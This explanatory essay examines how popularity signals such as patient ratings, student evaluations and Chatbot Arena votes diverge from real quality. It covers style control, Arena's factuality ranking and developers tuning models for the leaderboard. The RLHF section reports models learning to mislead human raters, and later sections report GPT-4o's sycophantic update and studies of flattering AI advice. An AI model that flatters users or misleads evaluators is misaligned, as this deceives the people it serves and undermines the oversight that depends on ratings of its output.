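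The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. Their death rate was 26% higher (95% confidence interval, 5% to 53%). These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, chronic illness and earlier use of care. One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments.

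But the study was observational, and illness could explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may feel grateful to them, and no survey captures every difference in health. By contrast, Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that a better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. Satisfaction therefore seems to be a poor guide to survival, but there is little reason to avoid a doctor because patients like them.

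*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) had a stronger design. It studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams, then goes on to compulsory advanced courses. Carrell and West could therefore measure how much each professor's students learned in the first course and how well they did later with other professors.

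Professors whose students did well in the first course got better ratings, but those whose students went on to do well in later courses tended to get worse ones. When students filled in the form, they could see that term's grade but not how well they would cope with next year's mathematics.

The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised first-course results by about 0.05 standard deviations. The academy is also unusual, and students who struggled in the first course may have worked harder in the next. However, *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar conflict at Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random.

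### What people notice in an AI's answer

Voters on Arena pick winners even when there is almost nothing to judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were plain greetings, such as "hi there". The replies to these often hardly differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts.

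Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary. Some voters may have preferred one greeting, but either way, votes on greetings don't measure the models' accuracy, and they count as much as votes on a tax question.

People may mind factual errors in an answer less than faults they can see. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. It also found that rating several qualities separately, instead of giving one overall judgment, improved AI judges' ratings, especially on accuracy. The change didn't significantly improve crowd workers' ratings, perhaps because being asked about accuracy doesn't give people the knowledge to judge it.

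AI judges have the same weakness when they give an overall preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) reports that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or the ability to follow instructions. A developer who replaces human voters with an AI judge may therefore reproduce the problem faster, unless the judge has to check particular claims.

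### Style control

One way to reduce the problem is to estimate how many votes style wins and subtract them. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced this method in August 2024 and called it style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that it adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

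Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, each *z* is a difference in style between the two answers, and each *γ* is the effect of that difference on the vote. The software estimates the strengths and the effects from the votes. Because a model's answers vary in length, the software can credit the length term with the extra wins the model gets when its answer is longer than its opponent's.

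The method divides the difference in length between two answers, counted in tokens, by their total length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore comes out as 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalized these values so that the four effects were comparable.

Length had a much larger effect (0.249) than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019). If these effects are per standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes against an equally strong model. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 29 points between first and tenth place in November 2026. The same difference in lists would add about five points.

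The ranking changed substantially below the top:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small, cheap models, had tied with much larger models but then fell behind them. On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh.

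Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length did, even though the formatting effects are small. This happens because long answers tend to have more lists and headers. When the formula leaves out length, the formatting estimates include part of length's effect, and the estimate for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a problem step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. If voters prefer the answer because it is right, the formula may attribute some of their votes to length. The existing votes can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness, so LMSYS wanted to run randomized trials.

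In April 2025, the site extended the method to emojis and tone. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the adjusted ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

However, most of tone's apparent advantage came from length, formatting and the models' strengths. Once the formula accounted for these, a very positive tone had about an eighth of the effect of length. Emojis had almost no effect.

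One of the very positive answers that LMArena quotes is to a question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. It names James Dean, adds stories about the dog riding in his Porsche, and lists books and magazines as sources. A voter who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell from the reply whether any of this was true. Style control would reduce the credit for its length and emojis, but it would do so equally for a correct answer that was just as long and cheerful.

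Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to its changelog, Arena made the ranking without style control the default for search again in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently.

### Arena's factuality leaderboard

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that checks answers for errors directly. Its announcement explains that voters often can't judge accuracy and that checking facts by hand takes too long. The standard ranking still uses votes alone, so visitors have to switch the new one on. The new ranking covers the text leaderboard and the leaderboard for models that search the web.

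The check has five steps:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. Software splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check online. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "the current president is doing a good job" doesn't.
3. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.
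4. The software averages the probabilities for each answer.
5. The answer with the higher average wins the comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.

A model that makes no checkable claims ties with an opponent whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. If neither model makes any checkable claims, the battle doesn't count towards accuracy.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims in about 170,000 battles. On the text leaderboard, the average answer made five claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false one. The real share is likely to be lower, because errors probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, but false claims are still common enough to affect many votes.

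Web-search answers had a slightly higher share of true claims, 89%, but made nearly ten claims each. By the same calculation, up to 69% of these answers would contain an error. So an answer can seem more thorough and have a higher share of true claims, yet be more likely to include a false one.

#### Combining accuracy with votes

Arena fits one set of scores to both votes and accuracy comparisons, weighting votes at 75% and accuracy at 25%. With only two models, this amounts to a weighted average. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes against B but only 30% of the accuracy comparisons. A's combined result is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%, which reduces its rating lead from 70 points on votes alone to 17.

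A would still be first. Arena says its weighting makes it practically impossible for an inaccurate model to top the leaderboard, but this depends on how close the votes are. A model that wins 60% of the votes keeps its lead unless it loses at least 80% of the accuracy comparisons. A model that wins 52%, which is more typical among the leaders, loses its lead if it loses 56% of those comparisons.

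Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains why accuracy doesn't get all the weight. If it did, a model could get a perfect score by never claiming anything, and an entirely true answer with very little information would outrank one with a lot of useful information, 90% of it true.

#### Which models moved

Arena recalculated the scores with accuracy weights from 0% to 100%. Its write-up gives the direction of the changes but not their size in points or ranking places.

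| Developer | Change as accuracy counts for more | Accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models rise or stay level | The only developer to improve steadily |
| SpaceXAI | Grok models rise or stay level | Fell sharply with Grok 4.1, then recovered |
| Anthropic | Claude models fall or stay level | About level over the past year |
| Google | Gemini models fall or stay level | About level over the past year, with Gemini 2.5 still the most accurate |
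| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Much better than the first Muse Spark, but still behind |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.1 falls heavily | – |

Muse Spark 1.1 shows how widely votes and accuracy can differ. It joined the text leaderboard on 10 July, and The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI test results, listed it sixth of 374 models, with 1,490 points. Four days later, Arena named it one of the two models that lost the most when accuracy was counted.

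Arena also found that people generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate. This may help explain why OpenAI had no models in the top 20 in November, although both companies had released new models by then.

Votes and accuracy had a weak positive correlation across all models. A higher-ranked model is therefore slightly more likely to be accurate, but the correlation is too weak for someone who needs accurate facts to rely on the ranking.

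Most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more, but some loss is expected. Models at the top of a vote-based ranking did exceptionally well in votes, so they will usually look less exceptional on any measure that correlates only weakly with votes. The same would happen if Arena re-ranked the models by speed. Differences between models with similar votes are more informative, because this effect is about the same for all of them.

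#### What the check can miss

The accuracy score gives every claim equal weight. If two answers contain the same number of claims, a wrong publication date lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine. The score also does not count errors other than false statements of fact. For example, financial advice could be true in every sentence and still be bad because it leaves out the main risk.

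AI models check the claims, which could introduce another bias. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Looking up a claim leaves less room for favoritism than choosing the better answer, and the adjustment in the third step should help. Still, Arena's explanation of the method doesn't name the models. It would be useful to know whether the ranking stays the same when a different company's model does the checking.

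Whether a claim is judged true also depends on what people have put online. Arena found that answers were least accurate on legal and government questions and most accurate in mathematics. Law changes often and differs between places, so the models may make more mistakes about it, but the checkers may also have more trouble finding the right source.

### Training a model to win approval

Undetected errors do more damage when developers also use people's ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer adjusts a model to produce more of the kind of answer that people rate highly, so training can reinforce errors that raters miss.

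In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. One reward signal came from Chatbot Arena votes. People approved of more of the models' answers after training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

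The models were small even for 2024, and people with more time would have caught more errors. The study is best read as showing that approval and correctness can diverge during training. It can't show how often that happens in the much larger models companies now train with many other signals, including automatic checks of mathematics and code.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger case followed within a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI says the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

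By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had wanted to improve the model's personality and had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

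The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and gives a more specific cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

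Training can start to favour flattery even if the main signal gets no worse. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.74. If approval has 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. Above 40%, training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

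The company chose the users' reactions over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had correctly measured whether people liked the model, but part of the problem was that people can like a model that gives wrong answers.

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible for the update. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the change, but it reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

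The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help if users eventually tire of flattery or find out that the advice was bad, but not if they never see the results of the advice. OpenAI's commitments in the second explanation deal with this problem better, because the company said it would test specifically for sycophancy and would block a release over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good.

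### Do people recognize flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether users notice when an advisor giving personal advice always takes their side. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, eleven leading AI models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

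One writer asked whether it was all right to leave trash hanging on a tree in a park with no trash cans. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply said the missing cans meant visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves in it and saw either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people talked with an AI model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of the model.

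| Effect of the sycophantic AI, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so there was no sign that only gullible people were affected.

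A possible reason is that flattery works partly by leaving things out. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Readers may not notice that an argument is missing, even though they can object to a bad one.

The results held up in a larger set of three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*. They also found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The same team ran all the experiments, though, so this is not an independent replication.

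Cheng and colleagues relied on forum votes, which are also a popularity signal, to decide who was in the wrong. The voters had nothing personal at stake, which makes them better judges than the person who wrote the post. But they heard only one side of the story and could read one another's comments, so their errors may not have been independent. The researchers note that the human replies probably reflect American norms. The experiments measured whether people intended to apologize, and some who intended to may not have done it.

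The finding about ratings still holds. People gave higher marks to the model that took their side, regardless of who was right in the conflict, and a company that trained on those marks would get a more sycophantic model.

### When preference is the right measure

Preference is a good standard when the purpose of an answer is to please the user. A birthday poem can't be checked for correctness, so if most people prefer one poem to another, that is about the best evidence there is that it's better. A model that often writes the preferred poem is better at writing poems. The same is true for the tone of an email or the look of a website.

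Style can matter for factual answers too. A chapter on training models in a Manning textbook argues that style is closely tied to information, and that human feedback would have some value even if it only made models more fun to use. Arena also defends rewarding good formatting and prose, because an answer has to communicate. An accurate explanation of a mortgage doesn't help someone who gives up halfway through, and the reader is the best judge of whether they understood it.

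Readers are better at judging whether they like an explanation than whether it is true. Most requests involve both taste and accuracy, so any single ranking is a compromise. Arena's 25% weight for accuracy is too high for someone who wants a poem and probably too low for someone asking about medicines.

In the earlier example, where A won 60% of the votes and 30% of the accuracy comparisons, A leads if accuracy has less than a third of the weight, and B leads if it has more. A is the better choice for writing a wedding toast, and B is the better choice for checking whether two drugs are safe to take together.

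## How developers select and tune models to win votes

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on ratings from its own users. A developer that wants a high Arena rank can instead tune a model to the preferences of Arena's voters, or test several versions and keep the one that scores best. The best-known case is also from April 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick

That month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its files. It entered Arena's ranking in second place, but the version voters had judged, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version was a different one, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct.

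When Arena tested the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick, it came 32nd. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Arena published more than 2,000 of Llama 4's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

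Whether Meta broke a rule is less clear. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". But Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. AINews reports that Arena's moderators also apologized and changed their rules.

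### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's own practices favored a few large developers. The team combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

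"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private tests by collecting Chatbot Arena battles from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models which company had made them. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and the period may not be typical because it included a big launch by Meta.

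Large developers also received more data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt users send to that model, so Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of the battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models had 61.4% in total, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source ones. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small developer, ever appeared in more than 3.3%.

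Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call all 205 removals silent, but at least nine of those models must have been listed as retired, because 205 and 47 add up to 252, nine more than the total. Arena had removed 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the others.

Removing a model can distort a ranking if users' questions change afterwards. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another. If Arena retires D before the second kind becomes common, D's score still reflects the tasks it was bad at, and the other models' ranks change too. The simulation uses four invented models, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

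### What the 112% gain measures

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. Each copy answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena built from its users' questions. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
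|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative increase of 112%. An AI judge evaluated these answers, not Arena users, so the increase does not measure a change in Arena score. ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a model trained on Arena data might score better with the AI judge than with people.

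Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data produces gains specific to Arena, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. But MMLU is a poor test of that claim, since a model can learn to write more useful answers to open questions without learning any new facts. A better test would use open questions from people who had never visited Arena.

A simpler reason to expect Arena data to help on Arena is that users repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

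### The best of 27 scores

Private testing can raise a published score even if a developer learns nothing from the data. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score includes some random error, and the highest one probably belongs to a lucky variant. This upward error, which arises when someone reports the best of several noisy scores, is called selection bias. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected bias depends on the number of variants:

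| Variants tested | Expected bias of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

On the November 2026 leaderboard, a score based on 3,000 votes would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants of a model would score about 12 points too high. An extra 12 points would have lifted the ninth-placed model to fourth.

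Real variants are not equally good, so a developer that picks the highest score also tends to pick a variant that voters really do prefer. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the standard error is σ, the best of 27 scores is expected to exceed the variants' average true score by

$$2\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

A share τ²/(τ²+σ²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. With a standard error of 6 points, the gain divides as follows:

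| Spread of true scores (τ) | Total gain | Real gain | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 points | 17 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 18 points | 38 | 34 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more a developer gains from testing them, and the less of that gain is an illusion.

Singh and colleagues simulated the same process and reported much bigger gains, about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another. These results would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively, so the size of the gains depends on how different the researchers assumed the variants to be.

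The researchers also tried this on Arena itself. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so at least part of it was probably real.

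### Arena's reply

Arena, which was then called LMArena, answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The evidence settles some of the disputes.

| Dispute | Arena's reply | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of the data | It is 40.9%, not 8.8% | The two sides nearly agree. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. |
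| A gain of 100 points from private tests | Selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and less as new votes arrive | Arena is about right on luck, for which the arithmetic above gives 14 points. Real differences between variants can add more. |
| Different scores for identical models | The margins of error overlap | This is true, but developers can still benefit from the difference. |
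| The 112% gain | It comes from an AI judge and a fixed test | Arena is right. |
| More battles for large developers | Arena shows the best models more often to please users | Both sides accept that this happens and disagree about whether it is fair. |
| An unstated policy on private tests | The policy has been public since March 2024 | Each side is partly right. |
| Special treatment for large developers | Anyone may test as many variants as Arena has room for | Unsettled |

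Two identical copies of a model landed four models apart on the leaderboard. LMArena argued that their margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence that the rankings would differ. But a developer allowed to choose between the copies will publish the higher score, and selection bias depends on this kind of random difference.

The dispute about an unstated policy involves two rules, one allowing private testing and another allowing developers to test several variants of a model. The rule on private testing was public by April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it. But the existing policy apparently did not make clear that developers could test several variants, since Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" this.

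It is harder to tell whether Arena favored large developers. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine private models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues, however, say that Cohere had never tested a private variant before their study, and that they learned others were testing several at once only when they contacted Arena in November 2024. Even if the rules allowed every developer to do this, only those who knew about it could benefit, and neither side has published records of whom Arena told.

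### Arena's rules today

The current version of Arena's policy is the undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. It covers agent mode, which began on 4 June 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, so it is later than the other version in circulation, dated 30 April 2026.

Arena's current policy still lets developers test several variants privately. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the developer withdraws it sooner, and then gives the developer the results. It also shares the conversations to help the developer improve its models. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model.

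Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, though it began publishing a list of retired models in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

A developer can also put a model on the leaderboard while it is available only on Arena, provided the developer confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release and publicly promises to release it within two weeks. If the two models turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. The experimental Maverick would have violated this rule. Meta could have complied by releasing the chat-tuned version, and people who chose Maverick for its rank would then at least have received the model that voters liked.

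Since September 2025, Arena has labeled the scores of models it tested privately before release "preliminary" until they collect enough fresh votes after release. In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes, and only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but does not specify how many votes are required.

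#### What fresh votes can fix

New votes correct for luck in the selected variant's score, because new voters have no reason to repeat the old errors. How quickly they do so depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes, which the policy doesn't specify. Suppose the best of 27 equally good variants scores 12 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If Arena discards those votes, the expected bias disappears immediately. If it keeps them, 3,000 new votes reduce the bias to about 6 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about 1.

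Collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing a variant that voters really prefer. Arena defends this advantage, saying that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. That is fair if voters can recognize the best model. But if they judge only by charm, and charm is unrelated to accuracy, the winning variant will on average be as accurate as the others, however many new people vote.

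A developer also keeps what it learned from private conversations, even when its model is ranked on fresh votes. And developers may soon need few votes to choose a variant. Since July 2026, Arena has also published rankings produced by software trained on millions of its users' preferences. A developer with similar software could compare thousands of variants without showing them to anyone. Fresh votes would lower the ranking of a variant the software had overrated, but not of one whose style voters liked.

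#### Publishing every score

Even if Arena published every private score, developers could still benefit from luck by releasing near-copies of a model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that this can work even when the Bradley-Terry model describes voters perfectly. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at first place. The copy also competes with the original, but this effect is small. Copying helps when the model has a reasonable chance of coming first, and the benefit shrinks as votes accumulate.

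Hays and colleagues propose that each developer also rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits two identical models, X and Y, and ranks X higher. If X scores 1,500 and Y scores 1,512, both get 1,500. If X scores 1,512 and Y scores 1,500, both keep their scores. Either way, the developer's best score is the one X earned, so submitting Y doesn't help. The developer would have to submit its ranking before seeing the votes, since otherwise it could copy their order.

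### Why developers keep tuning

A developer might prefer to spend its money on general improvements, but it has to consider what its rivals will do. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyze this as a game. Each model has a true quality that developers know but the leaderboard's designer doesn't. Developers can raise their scores by paying for extra training aimed at the test, and each developer's reward depends only on its model's rank.

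The game settles down if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing its own effort alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium, nobody pays for extra training and the models rank in order of true quality. But this equilibrium exists only if, for every rank *r* below first,

$$c(e_r)\ge R_{r-1}-R_r$$

Here *e<sub>r</sub>* is the extra training that the model in place *r* needs to overtake the one above it, *c* is the cost of that training, and *R* is the reward for each place. If overtaking costs less than the higher place is worth, the game never reaches a stable outcome.

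Suppose two developers' models score 80 and 79 before tuning, each extra point costs $2 million, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and ties go to the better model. If neither developer tunes, the one with the weaker model can take first place for slightly more than $2 million. The other developer responds, and the contest continues until the stronger model reaches 84 points at a cost of $8 million. Overtaking it would now cost the weaker model's developer more than $10 million, so that developer spends nothing. But then the stronger model's developer no longer needs to spend the $8 million, and once it stops, the weaker model can overtake again.

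The proof assumes that each developer chooses a fixed amount of effort and that scores contain no noise. It does not show whether developers could reach an equilibrium by choosing their effort at random. Even so, the condition for endless tuning seems likely to hold near the top of Arena, where scores are very close.

#### Training every model for the test

Chen and colleagues recommend tune-before-test, in which the test's designer gives every model the same training for the test before scoring it. Further training helps less and less, so a developer gains little by adding its own.

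One experiment tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared training, one model needed only 18 extra training steps to overtake another. After 3,000 shared steps, it would need at least 384,668 more. That figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps, so it is very uncertain, but the number of extra steps needed clearly rises steeply with shared training.

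This remedy suits tests with fixed tasks and models that the designer can train, but Arena's users ask whatever they like, and many leading developers don't share their models' weights. Style control is perhaps Arena's closest equivalent, since it reduces the reward for longer answers, but developers can still tune a model in ways that the formula doesn't measure.

#### Tuning that improves models

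Competition for rank can also lead developers to make real improvements. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzes how developers would divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win as many comparisons as possible. Developers with similar strengths tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths may specialize. In one example with two developers and two skills, each developer is four times as productive as the other at a different skill and invests only in that skill.

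In data from Arena and OpenRouter, Raman and colleagues found that developers improved most in categories where they lagged behind competitors, but kept some of their distinct strengths. The top of the ranking became more crowded, and usage spread across more developers. Some of the catching up may be due to chance, because a category score that is low through bad luck will probably be higher next time.

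In their model, investment always improves a skill, whereas Chen and colleagues also allow for training that raises only the score. Researchers can't tell from Arena votes alone which kind of training a developer used, but they could check whether models that gain votes in a category also improve on tests of the same skill that their developers had not seen.

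## Fake votes and rankers paid by those they rank

A developer that tunes a model for votes still has to win them from real people. Some sellers and advisors instead buy reviews, followers or repository stars in bulk. Researchers have measured how common these purchases are and, less often, how well they work.

### Bought reviews, followers and stars

Fake reviews are hard to study because a good fake looks like an honest review. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio avoided this problem by watching Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, where the sellers offered refunds to people who bought a product and praised it. The researchers identified about 1,500 products from these posts and tracked their ratings and sales.

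While sellers were buying reviews, their products' average ratings and review counts rose. Once the buying stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up, especially for new products. Many of the sellers therefore seem to have had poor products, rather than good ones that needed a few early reviews. The researchers also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of the bought reviews on sales and found that it was large.

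The one-star reviews appeared because customers could tell that the product was bad. Fake praise for a doctor could go uncorrected for much longer, because medical treatment is a credence good, meaning that patients often can't judge its quality even after receiving it.

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) gives a rough idea of how common fake reviews are. Yelp's software had filtered out about 16% of the Boston restaurant reviews in the study as suspicious, though the filter surely hides some honest reviews and misses some convincing fakes. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious praise.

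The best figures on fake followers come from one seller, Devumi. The New York Times reported in *The Follower Factory* (2018) that Devumi had supplied customers with more than 200 million Twitter followers, using at least 3.5 million automated accounts that it sold many times over. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against Devumi in 2019 and said its buyers included investment professionals and partners in law firms. The commission has since banned the sale of fake reviews and followers.

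Devumi's sales don't show whether the purchases brought in any clients. The closest evidence is the later Music Lab experiment, where most songs' false popularity became real over time, but an advisor with bought followers still has to persuade someone to hand over money.

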